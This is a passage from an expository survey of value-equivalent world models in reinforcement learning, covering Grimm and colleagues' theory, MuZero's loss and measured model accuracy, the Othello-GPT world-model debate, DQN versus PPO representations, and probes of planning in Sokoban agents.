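Even if Π contains every policy, the class of properly value equivalent models can include models other than the true one. Grimm and colleagues show that a model belongs to the class if, for each policy, a single Bellman update in the model leaves that policy's true value function unchanged. Each policy's update therefore has to be correct only for that policy's own value function, whereas the earlier definition requires it to be correct for every function in 𝒱. In the building, every policy has the same value function, so a model can split probability between A and B in any way after "left", and in any way after "right", and still be properly value equivalent, although only one combination of splits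 is true.

If the model can also have its own rewards, it can differ much more from reality and still predict every value correctly. A construction from the paper's proofs, applied to the building, gives a model in which no action ever moves the agent. The reward per step is 0.09 at S, 0.1 in either room and 0 at the exit. With γ at 0.9, the values are 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 at S, 1 in either room and 0 at the exit, which are the same as in the real building.

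The model is just as free to be wrong about anything in the environment that doesn't affect value. If a lamp in the building switches on and off at random, and each state records whether it is on, values still depend only on where the agent is. The expected next value is the same whatever the model predicts about the lamp, so the model can predict that the lamp is always on, always off or on every other step. Grimm and colleagues prove the general version by constructing a different false model for each possible setting of the irrelevant variable. They compare such variables to the background of an image.

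Their proof requires that no policy in Π has a value that depends on the irrelevant variable. This condition holds in the building described, where all policies have the same value, but it could fail if each room had two levers and only one gave reward. A policy that pulled the rewarding lever only when the lamp was on would collect less reward with a flickering lamp than with a permanently lit one, so a model in which the lamp is always lit would overestimate that policy's value. The lamp would then be irrelevant only for policies that ignore it, much as bisimilar states have equal values only under policies that treat them alike.

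Planning in any properly equivalent model still gives an optimal policy, as long as Π contains all deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state). Suppose a deterministic policy were optimal in the model but not in the environment. Then another deterministic policy would have a higher value in the environment from some state. Both policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, so the second would also be better in the model, and the first would not be optimal there.

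That guarantee holds only if we include every deterministic policy. If we leave one out, the model can give that policy any value, and it may be the only optimal one. But the version of Four Rooms in the 2021 paper has 104 states and four actions, which makes 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies, or more than 10⁶². For their tests, the researchers trained models on samples of 100,000 policies.

In one of these tests, the researchers started 120 models from random transition probabilities and rewards, and trained them towards equivalence of order 1, 30, 40, 50, 60 or infinity. As the order increased, the trained models differed more from each other, and the region of models that planned optimally grew. The researchers then picked one properly equivalent model at random and simulated the environment's optimal policy in it. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow.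 These impossible moves balanced out, so every policy still had its correct value.

### MuZero's loss

MuZero is a DeepMind program that achieved state-of-the-art results in chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. A network turns the current observation into a list of numbers, z⁰. The model takes z⁰ and the next action and produces z¹, then takes z¹ and the action after that, and so on for K steps. From each list, other parts of the network predict a reward and a value. In the simplified form that Grimm and colleagues analyse, training minimises

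$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k} - v(z^k)\big)^2 + \big(r_{t+k} - \tilde r(z^k)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here r_{t+k} is the reward the agent actually received k steps later, and r̃(z^k) is the prediction. V_{t+k} is the value target, which combines the next few actual rewards with an estimate of later rewards from a search through the model. The real program also trains the network to predict which actions the search will favour, and uses cross-entropy instead of squared error.

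This loss never compares z^k with the observation at step t+k, so training does not directly encourage the model to predict the appearance of the screen or board, except where rewards, values and the search's choices depend on it. The reward term does rule out the motionless building, whose totals are right and individual payments wrong, but it would not rule out the swapped rooms.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the square of the model's proper-equivalence error for the policy generating the data is at most a constant times the average of this loss, so if the loss goes to zero, the error does too. The proof, which they say "abstracts away many details", assumes that errors in the value estimate are reasonably smooth and that the search's value estimates match the network's. It also leaves out the training of the policy.

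So the theorem guarantees accuracy for one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires accuracy for all deterministic policies. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues interpreted MuZero more generously. They conjectured that it trains on many policies and many functions at once, because it predicts the outcomes of varied action sequences and splits value into many separate quantities. They thought this might come close to covering everything a planner needs, which would perhaps explain why MuZero outperformed its predecessors. The difference matters for faithfulness, because a model trained on one policy can be wrong about much more than one trained on many policies and functions.

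In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues tried to move MuZero towards the stronger guarantee. They stored up to 128 earlier versions of the agent's policy and value function, and trained the model to predict the values of those old policies as well as the current one. On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, this raised the median score relative to human players, and a test across games gave p = 0.044. The researchers describe the improvement as small but significant. The effect varied a lot between games, with the score rising from about 152,000 to 572,000 in Road Runner and falling from about 79,000 to 54,000 in Wizard of Wor. The higher median score does not show whether the model's transitions became more accurate.

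### When values are only nearly right

Exact equivalence fails if the rooms differ at all. If leaving B gave a reward of 0.99, the swapped layout would give slightly wrong values to "left" and "right", and would no longer qualify. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) therefore allows a tolerance ε. A model is approximately equivalent of order k if its k-step Bellman updates are off by at most ε for the chosen policies and functions. It is approximately properly equivalent if every policy's value is off by at most ε in every state.

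If that holds for all policies, planning with the model loses at most 2ε because, as with merged states, the errors for the chosen policy and the best one can add up. In the altered building, "left" is worth 0.9 and "right" is worth 0.891. The swapped model reverses these values, so ε is 0.009. The planner chooses "right" and loses 0.009, half the bound. The model is as wrong about the layout as it can be, with errors of 1 in the probabilities, but correcting it would increase the agent's reward by only 1%.

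An agent in training can check one-step or few-step updates more easily than whole value functions. Grimm and colleagues show that if k-step updates are accurate to within ε, on functions that include the value functions of the policies, then the values are accurate to within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With γ at 0.9, one-step errors can grow to ten times their size, but ten-step errors can grow to only about one and a half times theirs. The bound is loose. In the altered building, the one-step errors are also 0.009, so the bound would allow a loss of 0.18, twenty times the actual loss.

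Once errors are allowed, each added function places another demand on the model, and a model with little capacity may meet all of them badly. Grimm and colleagues report cases in which an agent with limited capacity got more reward with an accurate model for a few functions than with a less accurate one for many. Earlier work on value equivalence had suggested that more functions were better. Training a small agent for reward can therefore favour a model that covers less of the environment.

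### From adequate models to learned ones

We can't predict from these theorems which adequate model an agent will learn. If the agent's network can represent the true model, that model belongs to every equivalence class, whatever Π and 𝒱 are. Grimm and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest using other criteria, such as which model is simplest to represent or learn.

With enough capacity and data, maximum likelihood recovers the true layout of the building, but a loss based on values alone is no lower for that layout than for the swapped one. The diagonal moves in Four Rooms show that training on values can produce a false model. But that model was a table, in which correcting one state's transitions doesn't affect another's, and it started from random numbers. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so the result may not carry over.

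Value-based losses have also been hard to use in large networks. "Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" (2022) reports that value-aware methods had not delivered the gains that theory had led people to expect, and that existing approaches did poorly when combined with complex deep learning. Its method returns to the squared error between the predicted and observed next state, but weights that error by the gradient of the value function, so that mistakes count for more where value is sensitive to them. Wherever the value function has a slope, this loss penalizes the model for predicting a distant state of equal value. The model is therefore learning to predict the next state again, at least in the respects that affect the agent's current value estimate.

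## Does training by reward remove what reward does not need?

An agent in the two-room building gets the same return whether its model has the layout right, has it backwards or leaves it out. The model could therefore lose the accurate layout without reducing the agent's return, but something in training would have to remove it. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, and Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about whether anything in training does this. They disagreed in an online discussion of Othello-GPT, a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

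### Branwen and Turner

One version of Othello-GPT was trained on expert games and another on random legal games, and the expert version seemed to represent the board much less accurately. This section's question arose when a reader suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing the part that had learned the board, and then training extra layers on top of it to play well. The finished player would then contain a good model of the game.

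Branwen expected this to fail if training went on long enough. Othello involves no chance and no hidden information, so he argued that all networks trained to win must converge on the same optimal solution and ignore whatever on the board doesn't affect reward. He thought building in a model of the board wouldn't prevent this, just as a network shown the exact board would still ignore the irrelevant parts.

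His main example was a version of Othello in which the player can press a button labelled "win" on the first move. The optimal agent presses it and needs to know nothing else about Othello. He also pointed to chess endgame databases, which play perfectly but contain no concepts of chess. The finished table does not include whatever model of the game was used to compute it.

Both examples show that perfect play doesn't require a world model, but neither shows training removing one. An agent that finds the button early never sees the rest of the game, so it has no model of the game to lose. An agent that already played Othello well would learn to press the button if it were given one, but it might still have everything it knew about the game. The endgame table doesn't need concepts because it has an entry for every position it covers. Othello has far too many positions for a network to store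 a move for each, so a network has to compute its moves, and keeping track of the board may be an efficient way to do that.

Turner called Branwen's claim strong and asked for evidence. Convergence results describe training until no improvement is left, but developers stop training large language models well before that, because continuing would be a poor use of computing power. Even if a network reached an optimal policy, many settings of its parameters would produce the same behaviour, some using a world model and others using rules of thumb. Turner thought the useful question was which of these settings a given starting network tends to reach, and he doubted that convergence theorems could answer it. He also objected to saying that an agent "only wants to maximize reward", because this confuses the learning process with the network it produces.

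Branwen conceded that, outside simple problems like Othello, he expected most agents to stop short of the optimum and retain traces of their earlier world models. If somebody put GPT-5 in a robot and trained it by reward, he doubted that it would ever lose most of its knowledge of the world, because it has so much capacity and its earlier training favours keeping abilities in case they become useful. He expected a greater loss in a smaller, specialised network distilled from the large one, meaning trained to reproduce its behaviour with less computation. Someone who examined the small network's understanding of the world might find parts of the large network's model missing. He also noted that designers can prevent forgetting by including a representation of the world's state in the training objective.

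Researchers still disagree about how far ordinary training goes towards the limit Branwen described, and whether that limit has the effect he claimed.

### What could push knowledge out

The basic training step doesn't remove useless knowledge. It changes each parameter according to how much a small change would affect the return, so it leaves a parameter alone if changing it would have no effect. Suppose a network has recorded that "left" leads to room A, and keeping this record doesn't affect how much reward it collects. Reward alone then does not favor erasing the record.

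Other parts of training can still erase what reward does not need. A small network has to use the same parameters for many things, so an update that improves its play may overwrite something else. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step. Training on the objective restores the useful parameters, but those that don't help with the objective keep shrinking.

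*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) measures how repetition and weight decay interact in a small network trained to match patterns to labels. Some patterns appeared much more often than others. Across 140 runs, the experiment varied the strength of the decay and how often a selected group of patterns appeared. With weak decay, extra repetition made little difference to what the network retained. With strong decay, the network did not retain the rare patterns even at the highest level of repetition tested. At intermediate strengths, repetition determined which patterns survived. The experiment didn't use reward, and every pattern counted towards the objective. But knowledge that never affects reward gets no reinforcement from it, so the result suggests that whether such knowledge survives depends on the strength of the decay and the length of training.

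An input can keep affecting a network that has learned to ignore it. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) examines several kinds of networks and learning rules. In all of them, stimuli the network had learned to ignore still caused fluctuations during learning, which could make its representations of the relevant stimuli drift over time. So if a network's output doesn't depend on an input, that is only weak evidence that the input hasn't affected its internal representations.

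### The two Othello networks

Branwen thought Othello-GPT already showed the effect, because the stronger player had apparently lost much of its world model. *Emergent world representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of Othello-GPT. Both learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or the board. The championship network learned from games between expert players, and the synthetic network from games of random legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to read from each network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white.

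In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested the same two networks by their behaviour. The compression test checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The distinction test used openings that lead to different boards, and continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network got right. They also replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones and counted how many games it still completed legally.

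| | Untrained | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error, linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest error, nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction recall (1 is perfect) | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games with 1% of moves replaced | – | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games with 10% of moves replaced | – | 5% | 97% |

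The championship network is worse on every measure, and replacing one move in ten wrecks nearly all its games. But the comparison doesn't support Branwen's argument, because neither network learned from reward. The championship network learned to predict experts' moves, and the games' results had no effect on its training. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, but these also learned by predicting moves.

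The championship network also trained on far less data. It used four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 games, while the synthetic network learned from 20 million games, almost 180 times as many. The championship network may therefore never have acquired a good model of the board. Its compression score of 0.00 is also the opposite of what Branwen's argument predicts. An agent that keeps only what matters for reward should treat different boards alike when the difference is irrelevant, but this network treated identical boards as different.

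The linear probes did badly on both networks, but this doesn't prove that either lacks a simple representation of the board. A probe can also fail because it tests for information in the wrong form. The researcher Neel Nanda later found that linear probes succeed on the synthetic network if they distinguish "my piece" from "their piece" instead of black from white.

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests that the variety of the data matters as well as the quantity. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes had a distinction recall of 0.20. A much larger network trained on 31 million routes, which varied slightly to imitate traffic, scored 0.24. Another network of that larger size, trained on 91 million random walks through the streets, scored 1.00. Having three times as much data may explain part of this improvement,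 but the earlier tenfold increase came with a gain of only 0.04. Networks that see only purposeful behaviour seem to learn less about everything off the usual path. The same could happen to an agent trained by reward as it improves and stops visiting bad situations, but its model would then be poor because it lacked experience, not because training had removed anything.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives better support for the general idea that networks keep what their objective needs. It examines how networks trained to predict the next move or step generalise to new tasks. The networks tended to group different boards together if the same moves were legal on both, so the paper concludes that they often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. This grouping fits the training objective, much as a reward-trained agent might group states of equal value.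 But a network that generalises this way may still hold information about the rest of the board, which a probe could find.

### Two algorithms in the same maze

Networks that do learn from reward allow a more direct test. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks to find the goal in a maze with six successive choices between two paths. One used DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns a value function only to help adjust it. Both networks received the same images of the maze and learned to solve it, and their designs differed only in their final outputs.

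The researchers recorded each network's activity in every state and measured how similar the patterns were. They compared two ways of grouping states: by whether they have the same best action, and by whether they are equivalent once the actions are relabelled. The second would group a corridor with its mirror image, for example, if turning left in one has the same consequences as turning right in the other. Bisimulation would keep these corridors apart because it compares the results of the same action in both.

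DQN's activity was similar in states that were equivalent after relabelling, and much less similar in states that only shared a best action. PPO showed the reverse. The two groupings overlap too little to explain this, since only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent. A third agent, trained on a smaller version of the maze, learned values, like DQN, but from its own current behaviour, like PPO. Its activity followed DQN's pattern, so the difference seems to come from the learning objective rather than from how the algorithms gather data.

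This supports Turner's point that one policy can have many internal forms. Two networks trained with the same reward in the same maze behaved equally well but organised information differently. PPO's grouping by best action resembles $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the coarsest abstraction in the earlier table. PPO's value estimates were also less accurate than DQN's, as you would expect if its representation distinguished less between values.

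The experiment also gives Branwen some support, because training by reward did make the representations of some states more similar. Similarity rose between all pairs of states early in training, then stayed high mainly for the pairs that each algorithm treats as equivalent. But a probe can sometimes still distinguish two very similar patterns of activity. The researchers used only one measure of similarity and acknowledge that others might reveal more. They found the same contrast in Cartpole and Pong, though DQN's grouping was weaker there, especially in Pong.

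The information the networks kept may affect what they can learn next. DQN agents trained on one Atari game and then moved to another generally benefited from the first game, while PPO agents mostly gained nothing or did worse. The researchers tested three games with three runs each, and they describe the link between grouping and transfer as a correlation.

### How many directions a value can teach

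An agent with an explicit world model often learns from several signals at once. For example, DreamerV3 trains its model to reconstruct images and predict rewards, while a memory carries information from one step to the next. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests what each signal contributes, using small models in artificial environments where the relevant variables are known.

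In the main experiment, four slowly changing variables determine part of an image, and a much more conspicuous distractor determines the rest. A DreamerV3-style model learns to reconstruct the image and to predict a target calculated from the four variables. A linear probe then estimates the variables from the model's internal state. Its score, R², is the share of their variation that it predicts, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

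When the target was a single number, standing in for a value, the probe scored 0.10 on the four variables together. When the target was all four variables, it scored 0.765. The image contained enough information for a score of about 0.85, so the first model was missing information it could have used. It had partly learned its target, since the probe scored 0.487 on the combination of variables that made up the target. If the four variables vary equally and independently, knowing that combination this well and nothing else would give a score of about a quarter of 0.487, or 0.12, close to the observed 0.10.

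Vakalis explains the difference by supervision rank, the number of independent predictions that training demands. Let L be the list of task variables and let the target be Y = UᵀL, where each column of U gives the weights for one prediction. The supervision rank is

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}\big(U^\top \Sigma_L U\big),$$

where Σ_L is the covariance matrix of the variables, which records how they vary together in the training data. For two independent variables a and b, predicting a + b and 2a + 2b has rank one, because the second prediction adds nothing. Predicting a + b and a − b has rank two. If a and b always rose and fell together by the same amount, a − b would never change and the rank would drop back to one.

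The two models in the first comparison also differed in how they encoded the target, so that comparison can't settle the question. In a cleaner experiment, Vakalis kept the design fixed and raised the supervision rank from one to four. The number of directions the probe could read clearly above a baseline also rose from one to four. Giving a single prediction more weight in training did not add a direction, and shuffling the targets removed the effect. The pattern was the same when the targets passed through the model's value predictor, where the average score over three runs rose from 0.110 to 0.545.

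This matches the theory of value equivalence, where a new function narrows down the possible models only if it is independent of the earlier ones. Vakalis notes that the low score for a single value does not refute that theory, because many values together can have a high rank. A single value has rank one here because Vakalis built it as one weighted sum. A more complicated reward could depend on several variables in ways that this measure doesn't capture.

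The experiments also show that models can keep information the task doesn't need. As Vakalis increased the weight on predicting the task variables, the model learned them better, but the distractor remained readable. In another environment, where all four variables were visible in every frame, a model trained only to reconstruct its observations learned all four. Adding a value target or the full set of targets did not change that number. The memory also retained a cue shown early in an episode whether or not the objective required it, although the trace weakened with time.

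But models don't keep everything they see. One environment had a hidden coefficient that a model could work out only by comparing successive frames. A model trained to predict the next observation didn't learn it in any form the probes could detect, probably because knowing it would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the coefficient as a target, the same kind of model could learn it. In one of the two runs, though, the model only memorised the training examples until Vakalis gave the target more weight.

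Chance and the length of training matter as well. Vakalis trained twenty models with the same design, data and schedule, near the point where models were just beginning to pick up a variable from changes over time. None passed the probe's threshold for that variable after 4,000 steps, but nine did after 16,000. The models differed only in their random starting points, so no one could have predicted which nine would pass from the rest of the training setup.

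## How accurate are the models inside agents trained for value?

To find out whether a network predicts correctly, and not just whether it tracks a variable, researchers have to compare its predictions with what the environment does. Much of this work concerns MuZero, which plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and the choices of its own search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, says the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". Later measurements suggest that these rules are often inaccurate even about reward.

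### Omissions, mergers and wrong predictions

A learned model can depart from the world in three ways. It can omit a variable, as a model of the two-room building would if it contained nothing about the flickering lamp. It can merge particular states, for example by giving rooms A and B the same code while distinguishing every other place. And it can mispredict the dynamics, by representing both rooms and then predicting that "left" leads to B. (Omitting the lamp also merges states, since it removes the difference between any two that differ only in the lamp. But a model can merge two rooms and still record location everywhere else.)

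These faults need different tests. Researchers can check for an omitted variable with a probe or with a decoder, a network that turns the model's code back into an image. They can compare the codes of two states to see whether the model has merged them. To catch a wrong prediction, they have to run the model forward and check the state it predicts.

### How well MuZero's model predicts reward

He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout, an Atari game where the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The agents in each group differed only in their random seeds.

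To test a model, the researchers took a state that the agent reaches in play and a sequence of h actions. They ran the sequence in the real environment and in the model, and added up the discounted rewards from each. The value prediction error is the difference,

$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\, \hat r_{t+k}\Big|,$$

where r is the real reward at each step and r̂ the predicted one. Suppose a model of the two-room building predicts a reward of 0 for going left from S and 0.8 for the step after that. The real rewards are 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 the totals are 0.72 and 0.9, so the error is 0.18. To test a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged over the action sequences that the policy would produce and only then took the size of the difference, so overestimates for some sequences can cancel underestimates for others.

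A low error on this measure doesn't make a model faithful, since the model with the swapped rooms would score a perfect 0.

When He and colleagues evaluated each agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew with the horizon. The longest horizons, ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, matched the number of steps the model predicts ahead during training, so the errors arose within the range that training covered. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that gathered their data.

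Proper value equivalence allows some errors of this kind. For example, the motionless model of the building gets every value right but predicts a two-step total of 0.171 from S instead of 0.9. MuZero's loss, however, penalises errors in each separate reward, so these agents did not fully meet their training objective.

The models made larger errors on action sequences that the agents were less likely to take. At each sampled state, the researchers tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The pattern held in all three environments and throughout training, and it seemed to get stronger as training went on.

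He and colleagues also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

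Training an agent for value equivalence therefore doesn't guarantee it, and the agent's model may be wrong even about value when the agent departs from its usual behavior. Suppose an agent in the two-room building has gone left almost every time, and its model puts the value of "right" at 0.3 when it is really 0.9. If the agent plans with this model, it has no reason to go right, so it may never get the experience that would correct the error. If the model had overrated "right" instead, the agent would have tried it and discovered the error.

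Training on value doesn't explain all of this, because a model trained to predict the next state from the same experience would also have seen few examples of "right". He and colleagues suggest that such a model might generalise better when data are scarce, because each observation gives it more to learn from, but they didn't train one to test this.

### How MuZero plays well with a poor model

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many action sequences in its model, arranges them in a tree, and favours the first actions that lead to good simulated outcomes. A part of the network called the policy prior predicts which actions the search will favour and steers the simulations towards them.

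To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of each imagined position by random play inside the model. They ran the search once with the policy prior and once with a uniform prior, which favours no action. With the uniform prior, search using the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much worse than the same search using the environment's true rules. With the policy prior, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the true rules again gave much larger gains. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never beat the prior alone.

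The policy prior helps partly by keeping the search where the model is reliable. He and colleagues found that, in Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps, the model's errors were smaller along the sequences the search explored with the prior than along those it explored without it. This would explain how MuZero can play so well with a model that is wrong about most of what could happen, since its search seldom relies on the model's predictions about unlikely actions.

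Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had already found in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) that a trained MuZero agent gains little from planning in most tasks. They trained several versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that a random network got 0% and the full version of MuZero got 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Deeper search raised this to 68.5% when used only to compute training targets, 66.7% when used only to choose actions during training, and 90.3% when used for both. Search after training added the remaining points, about ten. It was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, but made little difference in most other tasks.

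This result is limited evidence against the model, because most of the trained agents had little left to gain from planning, however accurate the model. When Hamrick and colleagues let them plan with the real simulator instead of the learned model, the median gain was only about 2 percentage points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also contained information that the agent couldn't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

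Hamrick et al. infer that the value function is also unreliable for actions the agent seldom takes. They tried breadth-first search, which examines all actions evenly instead of following the policy prior, and performance collapsed even with the real simulator, where the value function was the only learned component in use. Because He et al. removed the value network, their results show that the model has the same weakness.

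### Where the predicted states go

These studies measured rewards and returns. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) instead examines how MuZero encodes states. Its main example is MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and the state consists of the car's position and velocity. MuZero's encoder turned each state into four numbers, which the researchers projected into three dimensions and plotted.

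The plot recovered much of the true layout of positions and velocities, with some regions stretched and others compressed, although training did not require this. States of similar value lay close together. That looks like a step towards merging states by value, but MountainCar can't show whether it is, because the task has one starting region and one goal, so states of similar value are usually also a few moves apart. De Vries and colleagues describe the grouping in terms of how many moves separate the states.

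They then encoded every real observation from one successful run and, separately, encoded only the first observation and let the model predict all the later codes from the actions. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted codes moved into a completely different region from the encoded ones. The same thing happened across experiments and repetitions. MuZero's loss contains no term that would keep the predicted and encoded codes together.

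This doesn't prove that the model predicted the wrong future, because two different codes can stand for the same state if the rest of the network computes the same reward, value and policy from both. To find out what a predicted code stands for, researchers have to decode it.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder on small-board Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few predicted moves and were blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, the errors were larger and grew quickly beyond five steps, the furthest the model had been unrolled in training.

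In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when no prediction was involved. The fault probably lies in the decoder. The agent averaged about 359 points, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball, and the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. A missing object in a decoded image is therefore poor evidence that the agent doesn't represent it.

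The Gomoku search trees contained clearer violations of the rules, but as with the diagonal moves in Four Rooms, the model still predicted the value correctly. It continued games that had already ended, and in one branch White completed five in a row after Black had won. The predicted value did not change after White's impossible win, and on average the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

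Guei and colleagues also found that errors partly cancel during search. A search averages many value estimates, and in Go some were too high and others too low, so the average was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. More simulations made the Go and Gomoku agents stronger, but search gave limited protection against errors in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where scores fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands.

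### What later agents changed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists work that extended MuZero (2019) to learning from less data, learning from fixed records, random environments and more complex actions. The important changes for the model's accuracy are two extra training terms, both of which de Vries and colleagues had proposed. A consistency term penalises the distance between the code the model predicts and the code the encoder produces from the real observation. A reconstruction term penalises errors in the image decoded from a predicted code. EfficientZero (2021), a successor designed to learn Atari games from little data, adopted a consistency term.

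The consistency term corrects wrong predictions, but it doesn't penalize the encoder for omitting a variable, because both codes then lack it and can still match perfectly. The reconstruction term pushes the encoder to keep whatever is visible.

Neither the reconstruction term nor the consistency term reliably affects the score. Guei and colleagues varied the weight of both in Go and Breakout and saw no clear trend in playing strength, although consistency made the decoded Breakout images much clearer. Hamrick and colleagues had also found that reconstruction made the model slightly more accurate without changing how the agent behaved. In these tasks, then, a model can become more faithful without the agent earning more reward.

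More recently, Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, showed that a consistency term doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Vakalis tested released versions of TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots trained with such a term along with reward and value. The test encodes a state, runs the model forward five steps under recorded actions, and compares the result with the code of the state that followed, on predicted reward, predicted value and the 16 directions in which the codes vary most. Each error is divided by the normal spread of that quantity, so a model that always predicted the average would score about 1.

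The table gives results for five sizes of the same multitask agent on the cheetah-run task. The Bellman residual combines errors in predicted reward and predicted value.

| Parameters | Return | Five-step error | Reward error | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.65 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.78 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.67 |
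| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.73 |

The largest model predicts much worse than a constant guess, and the agent that plans with it earns almost no return. Ranking the models by five-step error gives almost the same order as ranking them by return, with only the 5-million and 48-million models swapped. The reward error and the Bellman residual track return much less closely. The 19-million model, which earned the highest return, ranks second to last on both.

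Vakalis argues that checks on reward and value can miss failures that matter for planning. The table only partly supports this, because both checks also rank the largest model last. When Vakalis divided the reward and value errors by their normal spread, as the new test does, the resulting rankings also matched the order of the returns. The comparison covers only five models, and the collapse is specific to this task. The largest model earned between about 800 and 930 on two other tasks, where its five-step error was correspondingly low. Because the test compares predictions with the agent's own codes, it also can't detect anything the encoder has omitted or merged.

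### Planning without an explicit model

Agents with no explicit model can't be run forward in this way, so researchers have to find out whether they predict anything. The best-studied case is an agent trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that keeps a memory for each square of the board and updates it three times before every move.

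Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the network's memory of each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also output "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had computed something about the future that the board doesn't show directly.

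The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, giving it 15 more memory updates, the routes became better predictions of its later moves. Extra waiting time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage of training when these routes could first be decoded.

To test whether the routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a pattern to the first square of the long route, pointing along that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then took the long route to solve the level. Interventions on the agent's own path succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Interventions on a box's path succeeded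 in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded no more than about a third of the time on average. The agent therefore uses the information the probes read.

The probes decode a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. For squares the agent won't visit, the forecast is "never", which doesn't show what would happen if the agent pushed a box there. The forecast covers only the actions the agent intends to take, so it falls far short of a transition kernel.

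The network's weights encode more general information about where moves lead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how another DRC trained on Sokoban builds its routes. They found 59 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, that hold the planned paths. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Weights connecting the channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and negative signals at walls stop the path. The same weights apply everywhere on the board, so they encode where a push in any direction would lead from any square. Taufeeque and colleagues call these "some components of a transition model". By strengthening the weights that extend paths, they got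 the agent to solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

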